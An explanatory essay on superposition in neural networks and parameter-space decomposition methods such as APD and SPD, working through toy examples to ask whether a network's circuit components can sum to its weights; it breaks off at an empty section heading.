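# Superposition in weights: whether a network's components add up to more than its weights

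## What superposition is and what "more than the weights" can mean

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog in a picture or of French in a text, that the network represents as a direction in its activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next). When features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions overlap, so a signal along one direction also appears more faintly along others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small trained networks.

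Superposition complicates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks, because single neurons don't correspond to single features. Some researchers therefore split the network's weights into parts, hoping to find one part for each thing the network does. But if the same neurons serve several tasks, it is unclear whether the parts add up to the network's weights or to something more.

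### Layers, weights and pieces of weights

A standard layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and passes each result through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of the matrix belongs to one neuron. For example, if a layer has two inputs and two neurons with rows (1, 2) and (3, −4), then on the input (1, 1) the first neuron receives 1 + 2 = 3 and the second receives 3 − 4 = −1, so the output after the ReLU is (3, 0). Many layers also add a constant, the bias, to each neuron. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that biases can be treated as an extra column of the matrix. The examples below leave them out.

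The small network's parameter vector is its four weights written on one line, (1, 2, 3, −4). In a large network, the vector lists the entries of every matrix in turn and may have billions of them, but it is still a single vector. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no obvious division into parts.

One can, however, divide each matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the column times the j-th number of the row. Such a piece acts on an input in two steps. The row vector gives a weighted sum of the inputs, which is one number, and the column vector spreads that number over the neurons. The matrix above splits by columns into

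- the column (1, 3) times the row (1, 0), plus
- the column (2, −4) times the row (0, 1).

The matrix also equals (1.5, −0.5) times (1, 1) plus (−0.5, 3.5) times (1, −1). Both splits are exact, and the four weights give no reason to prefer either. A two-by-two matrix never needs more than two pieces, but one can always use more, for example by cutting a piece in half.

A circuit is the part of a network's computation that carries out one task. A component is a vector as long as the network's whole parameter vector, and it is meant to hold the weights of one circuit. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Filling in zeros for all the other matrices gives it the same length as a component, and several subcomponents can add up to one component.

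Researchers test whether a component matters on a given input by removing some or all of it from the weights (ablating it), running the network again and comparing the outputs. On the input (1, 0), the piece with the row (0, 1) in the split by columns contributes nothing, because its weighted sum of the inputs is zero. Removing all or half of it leaves the output at (1, 3). In the other split, both pieces contribute, and removing either one changes the output. So if most inputs have only one nonzero number, ablation gives a reason to prefer the split by columns, even though both splits sum to the same matrix. Weights can also have no effect because the neuron they feed receives a negative total, which the ReLU turns into zero.

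### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues describe the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. If the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of the activations with one direction gives the strength of that feature, with no contribution from the other features. But an m-dimensional space can hold only m directions at right angles to each other. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, and the dot product with one of them also picks up an unwanted signal, called interference, from active features whose directions overlap with it.

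Features can share neurons without their directions overlapping. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, because the dot product of their directions is zero. Shi and colleagues use the term "superposition" only when directions overlap and a single decoder, a function from activations to feature values, recovers every feature to within a stated error.

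The smallest case with more features than dimensions has two features and one dimension. Each feature is absent (0) or present (1). The network stores f₁ as +1 and f₂ as −1, so the single activation is h = f₁ − f₂. Two ReLUs read the features back, ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct |
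| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both missed |

When only f₁ is present, the read-out for f₂ receives −1, and the ReLU sets this interference to zero. When both are present, their signals cancel, as if neither were there. If the features can take values between 0 and 1, the failure is often partial. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 leave h = 0.5, which gives a reading of 0.5 for f₁ and 0 for f₂.

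The error this causes depends on how often the features coincide. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, both are present with probability p². At p = 0.01, both appear in one input in ten thousand, while f₁ alone appears in about one in a hundred. Researchers call rarely active features sparse, and sparsity makes the shared dimension worthwhile. Shi and colleagues compare it with storing f₁ exactly and always reading f₂ as absent, which has an expected squared error of p. The shared dimension gets both features wrong whenever they coincide, so its expected error is 2p², which is smaller as long as p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 for the shared dimension and 0.01 for the alternative. If the alternative reports the average value of f₂ instead of zero, its error falls to p(1 − p), and the shared dimension has the smaller error only when p is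 below one third. For sparse features, the shared dimension's error is still much smaller.

The nonlinearity is essential. However sparse the features are, a linear function of h can explain at most half of the variance of f₁, because f₂ contributes as much variance to h as f₁ does. The ReLU read-out explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99 percent at p = 0.01.

Training can produce this arrangement by itself. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the sparsity of the features and the importance of one of them in the training objective. The networks put the features in opposite directions only when the features were sparse enough, and the change between solutions was abrupt. Three features can similarly share a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one is active, its interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU removes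 it, but if all three are active at equal strength, they cancel to zero.

### The claim about weights and the reply

All of this concerns activations. Elhage and colleagues also found that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, and they conjectured that the networks people train in practice noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. Later work used "computation in superposition" to mean computing more functions than there are neurons, on features that are themselves in superposition. The imagined larger network would have more weights than the real one, but that doesn't by itself show that the parts of the real network, once separated, add up to more than its weights.

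In a 2025 forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a commenter argued that if a network is in superposition, its components should "sum to more than the weights of the model", since superposition just means that the same weights serve several computations at once. The paper's method, SPD, splits a network's matrices into rank-one subcomponents that must sum to the original weights. The commenter blamed this requirement for what looked like an empty result in one toy network, where SPD had divided the matrix leading into the neurons into one piece per input feature but left the matrix leading out of them as a single linear map.

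Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the paper, disagreed on both points. He answered that in his framework for circuits in superposition, the weights of the separate circuits "literally do sum to the weights of the whole network", and that he had not managed to devise a general framework in which they don't. He also rejected the commenter's account of superposition. In his view, circuits interfere because the weights of one circuit have a nonzero dot product with the activations of another. This can be true even if there is a particular set of vectors in parameter space that each implement one circuit. A layer can hold an overcomplete set of feature directions, meaning more directions than it has dimensions, but Bushnaq denied that parameter space can hold an overcomplete set of circuits, because there cannot be more circuits than weights.

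He was referring to the framework in *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024), which packs many small networks into one large one. Some of its mathematics turned out to be wrong, though the authors say this had little effect on the main conclusions, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gave a corrected version in 2025. The reply rests on a construction and an unsuccessful search for alternatives, and neither proves that the weights of a trained network divide in the same way.

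After rereading *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the commenter later noted that they had used "superposition" more loosely than Bushnaq did, and asked readers to replace it with "compressed computation" throughout the original comment. That phrase comes from a toy network that appears to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses it more generally, for how models compute despite having few parameters and few nonlinear units. The correction withdraws a statement about what superposition means, but not the underlying worry that a weight used for several purposes should count several times.

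The commenter and Bushnaq disagreed partly about what should count as a separate component. The commenter imagined a rotation applied to five sparse features in superposition, and expected five rank-one maps, one for each feature. Bushnaq saw no reason to split a linear map that treats the whole space alike, and would want separate components only where the network performs different computations on different features.

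### Number, size and sum

Components are vectors, and "more" has no settled meaning for vectors. For example, (8, 1) is neither more nor less than (4, 6). The claim that components are "more than the weights" can be about how many components there are, how much they contain, or what they add up to. A network with two weights, 4 and 6, is enough to show the difference.

**There may be more components than weights.** For example, the three components (4, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 1) sum exactly to the network's two weights, (4, 6).

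Bushnaq's remark that there can't be more circuits than weights still allows a matrix to have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. A matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns, for example, has 10,000 weights. The commenter believed that SPD could never find more subcomponents than the larger of the two side lengths. Bushnaq replied that it could, and that he had already obtained far more than that from one matrix of a tiny language model, though he called the result very preliminary. He conceded that no toy model in the 2025 paper shows this directly. The paper makes the weaker claim that the subcomponents may outnumber the smaller of the two side lengths. In an example from the company Goodfire's presentation of the method, a toy network stores five features in two dimensions, and SPD recovers five subcomponents, one per feature. A matrix that maps five features to two dimensions has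 sides of five and two, so five subcomponents exceed the smaller side but not the larger, and are half as many as its ten weights. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues does permit more subcomponents than a matrix has rows and columns.

**Size.** The components may together contain more numbers than the network does. For example, the components (1, 5) and (3, 1) again sum to exactly (4, 6), but they have four nonzero entries between them, while the network has only two weights.

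If there are more nonzero components than weights, there are also more nonzero entries than weights, because each component has at least one nonzero entry. The converse is false, as the example shows. Size can also be a practical matter of how many numbers one has to store. A full component takes as much memory as the entire network, even if most of its entries are zero. For the language model of 67 million parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, a hundred full components would take 6.7 billion numbers to store, and they give this memory use as their reason for working with rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece of a 100-by-100 matrix takes only 200 numbers to store, one column and one row, yet all 10,000 of its entries may be nonzero.

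The components may sum to a vector that differs from the network's weights. Suppose the weights are (4, 6), and one circuit uses only the first weight while another uses both. If each circuit's component contains a full copy of the weights it uses, the components are (4, 0) and (4, 6), which sum to (8, 6).

The commenter's reason, that the same weights serve several computations at once, best fits this last example, where the shared weight is counted twice in the total. Dividing the shared weight between the circuits, say as (1, 0) and (3, 6), restores the correct total, but each circuit then has less of that weight to work with than the network contains. Bushnaq's position requires that a division of this general kind exists in which every circuit still performs its computation.

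## Why one piece per feature overshoots a shared matrix

Some matrices can't be divided this way if every feature has its own rank-one piece. Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, and the next matrix multiplies everything it receives by 5. This matrix is 5I, where I is the identity matrix, so it has 5s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The feature directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

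An obvious piece for v₁ is the column 5v₁ times the row v₁. On the input v₁, the row gives 1, so the piece returns 5v₁, exactly as the whole matrix does. The same recipe works for v₂ and v₃, so each piece is sufficient for its own feature. But the pieces don't add up to the matrix:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece for v₁ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piece for v₂ | 1.25 | −2.165 | −2.165 | 3.75 |
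| Piece for v₃ | 1.25 | 2.165 | 2.165 | 3.75 |
| Sum of the pieces | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Original matrix | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The extra 2.5 comes from the pieces for v₂ and v₃, which also produce output when the input is v₁. The piece for v₁ returns (5, 0). The dot product of v₂ and v₁ is −0.5, so the piece for v₂ returns −0.5 times 5v₂, which is (1.25, −2.165). The piece for v₃ returns (1.25, 2.165). The second coordinates of these two outputs cancel, but their first coordinates add 2.5 to the 5 from v₁'s own piece.

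A ReLU that reads one feature from the activations can remove negative interference. Here, however, the negative reading multiplies a direction that points away from v₁, so the product points towards v₁. In general, the piece for vⱼ adds 5(vᵢ · vⱼ)² to the output along vᵢ. A square is never negative, so overlaps of either sign make the total too large.

### The size of the excess

For a general matrix M and T features in D dimensions, the piece for feature vᵢ is the column Mvᵢ times the row vᵢᵀ. The pieces sum to MS, where S is the sum of the T matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ.

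We can measure the size of S by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of a column times a row is their dot product, which is 1 when both are vᵢ. Each of the T terms in S therefore has trace 1, so S has trace T. If the directions spread evenly through the space, S stretches every vector by the same factor, so S equals that factor times I. Since I has trace D, the factor is T/D, and the pieces sum to T/D times M. The factor is 1.5 for the three directions above and 2.5 for five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

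The problem remains when the directions are spread unevenly. S has trace T whatever the directions are, so it can equal I only if T equals D. Some features may overshoot less than others, but the average factor over the features is never below T/D.

The essay *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives an example in which one piece per feature would be especially wasteful. A network might store the time of day as an angle in a plane and move it three hours forward by rotating the plane 45 degrees. Two rank-one pieces are enough for this rotation. With one piece for each of the 24 hours, each exact for its own hour, the pieces would sum to 12 times the rotation.

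### Shrinking the pieces to fit

Multiplying every piece by D/T, which is two thirds in the example, corrects the sum to exactly 5I. But on the input v₁, the feature's own piece then returns only 10/3 times v₁, while the matrix returns 5 times v₁. The pieces for v₂ and v₃ together supply the remaining 5/3 times v₁, although their features are absent.

Those pieces therefore can't be ablated without changing the output. Removing both leaves the output a third too small. Removing only the piece for v₂ gives (4.17, 1.44) instead of (5, 0), which is too short and points 19 degrees off. All three pieces are needed whenever any feature is present. That is worse than cutting 5I into its two columns, which never takes more than two pieces.

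Shi and colleagues list a measure called feature capacity that gives the same fraction. A feature's capacity is the fourth power of its direction's length, divided by the sum of the squared dot products of that direction with every feature direction, including itself. For three directions of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, each capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The three capacities add up to two, the number of dimensions.

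### Why no other choice of pieces works

So far, the row in each piece has been its own feature's direction. A proof using traces shows that other rows don't help. Let M be an invertible D × D matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. Let piece i be a column aᵢ times a row bᵢ. Suppose that each of the T pieces, acting alone, has the same effect on its own feature as M, and that the pieces sum to M.

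1. On the input vᵢ, piece i returns aᵢ multiplied by the number bᵢ · vᵢ. This must equal Mvᵢ, which isn't zero because M is invertible. Doubling a row and halving its column leaves a piece unchanged, so one can scale the row until bᵢ · vᵢ = 1. The column is then Mvᵢ.
2. The pieces sum to M. Multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ turns each column Mvᵢ into vᵢ and turns M into I. So the T matrices formed by a column vᵢ and a row bᵢ sum to I.
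3. Each of those matrices has trace bᵢ · vᵢ = 1, so their sum has trace T. The trace of I is D. Therefore T = D.

If there are more features than dimensions, the two requirements contradict each other. This answers a commenter's question in the forum discussion of the SPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues. The commenter wanted five rank-one maps for five features in superposition. They accepted that SPD doesn't produce these for an identity matrix, but asked whether it would for a rotation or a reflection. Both are invertible, so five exact pieces can't sum to either of them in fewer than five dimensions.

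A shortage of weights doesn't cause the overshoot. The matrix 5I has four entries, so Bushnaq's limit of no more circuits than weights would allow all three pieces in the table. The pieces are also linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Overlap between features alone doesn't cause the conflict either. If the network stores only the overlapping features v₁ and v₂, the columns 5v₁ and 5v₂ with the rows (1, 0.577) and (0, 1.155) give two exact pieces that sum to 5I. Each row is at right angles to the other feature's direction, so each piece returns zero when its own feature is absent. Participants in the forum discussion noted that linearly independent directions always allow such rows, but that the rows grow longer as the directions get closer together. A third feature at v₃ = −v₁ − v₂ reads as −1 on both rows, and no nonzero third row is at right angles to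 both v₁ and v₂.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires pieces of rank one. Suppose the piece for v₁ also multiplies the direction perpendicular to v₁ by −5/3, and the other two pieces do the same for their own perpendicular directions. Each piece still gives exactly the right output for its own feature, and the three now sum to 5I. On the input v₁, keeping both of the other pieces or removing both gives the correct output, (5, 0). But keeping the piece for v₂ and removing the one for v₃ gives (5, −2.89).

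A stricter ablation test excludes these pieces too. It requires that removing an absent feature's piece never changes the output, whatever other pieces have been removed. The piece for v₁ must therefore return zero on v₂ and on v₃. Since v₁ = −v₂ − v₃ and the piece is linear, it must also return zero on v₁, so it can't handle its own feature. This argument works for pieces of any rank, even if they don't sum to the matrix. It applies to any feature whose direction is a weighted sum of the others, and there are always such features when there are more features than dimensions.

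The trace proof also assumes exactness, but allowing small errors in strength doesn't help much. If each piece writes in the correct direction but with only a fraction of the correct strength, the same calculation shows that the fractions add up to D. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average piece writes with a quarter of the correct strength.

### Matrices that do split by feature

The proof doesn't cover matrices without an inverse, such as those that compress many inputs into fewer dimensions. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues begin with such a matrix, an embedding matrix W that maps the input features to fewer hidden dimensions. Its transpose maps them back, and a bias and a ReLU produce the output. Each feature has its own input coordinate, so the features don't overlap until W acts on them.

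Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write W as the sum of its columns, each multiplied by a row with a one in that feature's position and zeros elsewhere. If W stores three features at 120 degrees, the pieces are

- v₁ times (1, 0, 0),
- v₂ times (0, 1, 0), and
- v₃ times (0, 0, 1).

Every weight belongs to exactly one piece, so the pieces sum to W. If only the first feature is present, the other two pieces output zero, and removing any part of them doesn't change the result. The pieces' columns are the same overlapping directions as in the 5I example, but their rows are at right angles to each other.

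The matrix here has three pieces, although two would be enough to build it. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces with perpendicular rows and perpendicular columns, could never produce the third.

The read-out matrix splits by feature for another reason. Its piece for v₁ takes the dot product of the activations with v₁ and sends the result only to the first output. If only the first feature is present, the other two outputs receive −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without their pieces, those outputs receive zero directly, so the final output is the same. The pieces reproduce the network's behaviour after the ReLU but not before it, so the requirement of exactness does not apply to them.

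Using only the pieces for the features that are present depends on the ReLU removing all the interference. With five features at the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a bias of −0.31 is needed to suppress the interference from one neighbour. If a feature is absent but both its neighbours are present at full strength, its output receives 0.62 and stays positive after the bias. Reproducing this mistake requires keeping the absent feature's piece. According to *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, that is acceptable as long as such inputs are rare enough for the split by feature to use fewer than two pieces on average.

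Bushnaq saw no reason to split a purely linear map, but he said in the forum discussion that SPD usually splits a matrix into many subcomponents when a nonlinearity directly follows it. A participant asked about a language model that recognises more word pairs than its activations have dimensions. Bushnaq's first thought, offered without an experiment, was that the matrix leading into the neurons should have one component per pair.

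### A toy network with both kinds of matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) put both cases into a single network. They trained toy networks with 5 features in 2 hidden dimensions and with 40 features in 10, and inserted an identity matrix between the embedding and the read-out. This matrix doesn't change what the network can compute, but it receives all the features in superposition. Each feature was present with probability 0.05, at a random strength between 0 and 1.

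They expected SPD to find one subcomponent per feature in the embedding, but only one per hidden dimension in the identity matrix. That is what it found:

| Network | Subcomponents in the embedding | Subcomponents in the identity matrix | Direction match (embedding) | Length ratio (embedding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 2 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.010 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 10 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.031 ± 0.001 |

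To measure the match, they paired each column of the embedding with the subcomponent whose corresponding column was closest to it in direction. The direction match is the average cosine of the angle between them, and the length ratio is the average length of the subcomponent's column divided by that of the original. A perfect decomposition would score 1 on both. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the embedding, and the 15 unneeded ones shrank to almost nothing.

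The earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), did less well. Braun and colleagues reported length ratios of 0.893 and 0.935 on the same two kinds of network without the identity matrix, so APD's components were noticeably too short. With the identity matrix inserted, APD failed to recover the expected parts at all.

SPD splits the embedding by columns because the inputs are sparse. In the smaller network, an input with any feature present has 1.1 features present on average, so it usually needs only one piece of the column split, whereas it would usually need both pieces of a two-piece split. In the larger network, an average of two features are present, while the smallest possible split has ten pieces.

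In the identity matrix, the two subcomponents have no individual meaning, because many other pairs also sum to the identity. Both are needed on almost every input that contains a feature, so one would group them into a single rank-two component. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a tempting alternative, which arranges many pieces in a ring and uses only the one closest to the current input direction. Filler pieces, supposedly never needed, make up the difference between the ring's sum and the identity matrix.

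The 5I example shows why this fails. The ring is the three pieces that sum to 7.5I, and the filler is −2.5I. On the input v₁, keeping only the piece for v₁ gives the correct strength of 5, and so does keeping everything. But removing only the filler gives 7.5, and keeping only the filler and the piece for v₁ gives 2.5. SPD removes random amounts of the pieces it classifies as unnecessary, so its training includes such combinations and penalises the errors.

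SPD also requires its subcomponents to sum to the weights, so five full-strength pieces would have failed however the network used the identity matrix. Their failure alone doesn't resolve the commenter's objection, which was to that requirement. The stricter ablation test is a separate reason to reject the five pieces, since it doesn't depend on the sum. They would pass a weaker test that always removes the pieces of all absent features together. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that requiring ablation in any combination should prevent feature splitting, in which a method divides the same computation more finely as it gets more pieces.

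The argument against separate pieces holds exactly for the identity matrix on its own. In the trained network, the final ReLU can keep some errors in the hidden activations from affecting the output, so the argument doesn't rule out every finer split. The evidence against the remaining splits is that SPD didn't find any of them.

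## Whether circuits that share a neuron can be added together

The matrix 5I is linear, and a linear map gives little reason to separate the features that pass through it. Circuits that compute something also need a nonlinearity, and if a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, the circuits must share neurons. When they do, it is less obvious that the circuits' weights add up to the network's weights.

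In *stefanhex's shortform*, Stefan Heimersheim (stefanhex) uses "weight linearity" for the assumption that a network's parameter vector is a sum of components, each sufficient to carry out its own mechanism. Braun and colleagues, including Heimersheim, call it "parameter linearity" in the APD paper and state it as two conditions. The components must sum to the weights, and on any input, removing any combination of the inactive components, wholly or partly, must leave the output almost unchanged.

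The requirement that the components sum to the network's weights is easy to meet on its own. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with a separate component for every training input, chosen only to give the right output on that input. One last component equals the network's weights minus all the others, so the components sum exactly to the weights. One component is enough for each input, but together they are just a lookup table. The ablation condition excludes this decomposition, as it does the ring of pieces with a filler for 5I.

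### Removing a circuit without subtracting it

Heimersheim compares weight linearity with a weaker property, mechanistic faithfulness, an idea he credits to Bushnaq. A decomposition is mechanistically faithful in this sense if every ablation in it corresponds to some change in the original network's weights. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. There must then be seven parameter vectors:

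- θ(ABC), the whole network,
- θ(AB), θ(AC) and θ(BC), with one mechanism removed, and
- θ(A), θ(B) and θ(C), with two removed.

Mechanistic faithfulness only requires that these vectors exist. Weight linearity also requires that θ(ABC) = θ(AB) + θ(C) = θ(A) + θ(B) + θ(C), and so on for the other combinations. θ(A), θ(B) and θ(C) then determine the other four vectors, and removing C always subtracts θ(C), whichever other mechanisms remain. For 20 mechanisms, mechanistic faithfulness allows more than a million unrelated vectors, while under weight linearity only 20 can be chosen freely.

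In the 2026 paper, "mechanistically faithful" has a stricter meaning. Every subset of components that includes the causally important ones must be enough to compute the network's output. This is close to the ablation condition above. From here on, the phrase has Heimersheim's meaning.

The matrix 5I doesn't have even the weaker property if each of its three features counts as a mechanism. The feature directions sum to zero, so no change to the matrix can remove one feature and leave the other two unchanged.

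### A neuron that computes three ANDs

A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks in which each neuron does this for many pairs of inputs at once. Heimersheim thinks language models probably memorise facts in a similar way. To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model must respond to the combination of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", and it has memorised more such combinations than it has neurons.

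For example, if at most two inputs are ever active, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 when any two are active and 0 otherwise, so it fires for each of the three pairwise ANDs. The number it subtracts, here 1, is its threshold.

Splitting this neuron into one component per AND requires three components, each of which computes its AND when the other two are removed. Let the component for x₁ AND x₂ have weights a and b on those inputs and threshold t.

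1. If only x₁ is active, the output must be zero, so a can't exceed t. The same goes for b.
2. If both are active, the output must be 1, so a + b − t = 1.
3. Since a + b is at most 2t, it follows that 1 + t is at most 2t. So t is at least 1.

Three such components have a total threshold of at least 3, but the neuron's threshold is 1, so they can't sum to the neuron, whatever their other weights are. Dividing the neuron's outgoing weight among the components increases the total threshold further. A component with outgoing weight u must have a threshold of at least 1/u, so if the three outgoing weights sum to 1, the thresholds sum to at least 9.

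The most natural components give every AND its own copy of the weights it uses:

| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ AND x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ AND x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the components | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Original neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The summed neuron gives the same outputs as the original on all the allowed inputs. With one input active, it receives 2 − 3 = −1 and outputs 0, and with two active, it outputs 4 − 3 = 1. The two neurons differ on other inputs. If all three inputs were active, the summed neuron would output 3 and the original would output 2. If x₁ and x₂ were both 0.75, the summed neuron would output 0 and the original would output 0.5.

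Weight linearity holds for the summed neuron. If x₁ and x₂ are active, each of the other two components contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so removing them changes nothing. If fewer than two inputs are active, no component contributes a positive amount, so no combination can make the neuron fire. The two neurons compute the same function on the allowed inputs, but only one can be split into three ANDs. So whether a network's circuits can be added together depends on more than the function it computes on its data.

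Adding a fourth component with weights of −1 and a threshold of −2 would make the sum match the original. But with the other three removed and no input active, that component outputs 2, so the ablation condition excludes it.

The matching outputs occur only when the neuron has three inputs. A neuron with four inputs and a threshold of 1 serves six pairs, and the natural components for those pairs sum to weights of 3 and a threshold of 6. With two inputs active, the summed neuron receives 6 − 6 = 0 and doesn't fire.

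The original three-input neuron does satisfy mechanistic faithfulness. The table gives the weights for each AND alone, and adding any two of its components gives weights for two ANDs. For example, weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2 keep both ANDs that involve x₁ and drop x₂ AND x₃. But this raises one weight and the threshold from 1 to 2. Any set of weights that keeps two of the ANDs and drops the third needs a threshold of at least 2, because each input of the dropped AND must still have a weight of at least 1. So one can remove an AND from this neuron, but not by subtracting the weights that compute it.

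### The shared threshold

Heimersheim bases his intuition against weight linearity on a case where several inputs feed one ReLU neuron. The inputs share a threshold, so the neuron's response to one depends on the values of the others, and removing some inputs shifts the threshold that the rest have to pass. He infers that an input–output function can't work independently of the others, and that weights would have to be quite special for weight linearity to hold.

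The AND neuron does behave this way. Activating x₂ raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₁ is active, but has no effect if x₁ is inactive. Removing the weight on x₁ while x₁ is active therefore changes the effect of x₂. When x₁ is zero, removing its weight changes nothing, because the weight is multiplied by zero. Weight linearity only requires that inactive components can be removed, so the shared threshold isn't a problem for inputs that are exactly zero when absent.

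Because of interference, absent features in superposition usually still send the neuron a nonzero signal. If 50 absent features each send a signal of 0.02, they lower the effective threshold by 1, and removing their weights raises it again. If the signals have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.14. Heimersheim's objection is therefore strongest where interference is large or has a consistent sign.

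The treatment of the threshold matters too. Braun and colleagues don't divide a network's biases among the components, and keep them together as one component that is active on every input. If the AND neuron's threshold of 1 always stays in place, only the incoming weights need dividing. There is then a division by AND that sums exactly:

| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
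| x₁ AND x₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ AND x₃ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₂ AND x₃ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the components | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the threshold applied, each component alone makes the neuron fire only for that component's own pair. If x₁ and x₂ are active, the other two components contribute zero, so removing either or both doesn't change the total. But if only x₁ is active, the three components contribute 1, 1 and −1. Removing only the last leaves a total of 2, and the neuron wrongly fires.

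Every other way of dividing the neuron into ANDs has the same problem. With the threshold fixed at 1, a component must have a weight of exactly 1 on both of its inputs, so the two components that involve x₁ always give a total of 2 when x₁ is active alone. One could count the component for x₂ AND x₃ as necessary in that case, but it would be odd for the AND of two inactive inputs to be necessary. None of the undivided neuron's incoming weights are necessary when x₁ is active alone, since its output is zero with or without them.

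### One computation or three

One reply is that the neuron computes only one thing. Heimersheim accepts that 5I should be a single component, as APD would make it, and one could say the same of the AND neuron. The neuron detects whether at least two of its three inputs are active, and it outputs 1 whichever two they are. Its weights don't specify the three ANDs separately. In the networks of Hänni and colleagues, a later step identifies a particular pair by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both of its inputs, so the AND of that pair belongs to the whole group of neurons.

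This reply is weaker for the AND neuron than for 5I. No change to 5I can remove one of three features while preserving the others, but suitable changes to the AND neuron exist. Mechanistic faithfulness is therefore a reason to keep 5I whole, but not the neuron.

Heimersheim also credits Bushnaq with another argument, about description length. If a two-dimensional space holds 100 million feature directions, describing a two-by-two matrix as 100 million components takes far more bits than describing the matrix itself. At 32 bits per number, the matrix takes 128 bits, while 100 million rank-one components of four numbers each take 12.8 billion. Similarly, a neuron with 100 inputs has 100 weights and one threshold, but 4,950 pairs of inputs. Listing an AND for each pair takes far longer than describing a neuron that fires when at least two of its inputs are active.

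The result depends on what one counts, though. Braun and colleagues count the bits needed to describe the components used on each input, not the bits needed to store all the components. Describing an active component takes log₂ C bits to identify it among C components, plus α bits for each unit of its rank, where α is the numerical precision. Suppose α is 16 and one feature is present. Treating 5I as a single component of rank two takes 32 bits, with none needed to identify it. If each feature could have its own sufficient piece of rank one, the description would take 17.6 bits with three features and 42.6 bits with 100 million. Separate pieces would therefore take fewer bits than the single component when there are fewer than 65,536 features.

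So description length alone doesn't make 5I a single component when it has only three features. To exclude the pieces, we must also count the storage they require, or rely on the sum and the ablation condition. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't necessarily a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

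They also give a case in which a method could merge circuits that ought to stay separate. A toy construction fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same origin neurons or the same target neurons, so the eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. Any input that requires one of the eight circuits requires only this merged matrix, so counting the pieces required for each input gives no reason to separate the circuits.

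VPD, the 2026 method, encourages separation with a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a piece is needed. One piece needed on half of the inputs is therefore penalized more than two pieces needed on a quarter each. This helps when the separate circuits sum to the merged matrix, as in the toy construction, but not for the AND neuron, where no such sum exists.

Components could also be defined more broadly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and a function that gives its importance in the current context. On this description, three components could share a neuron's weights but differ in when they are important, so the function would distinguish the three ANDs even though the neuron's weights do not.

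### Dividing by input instead of by AND

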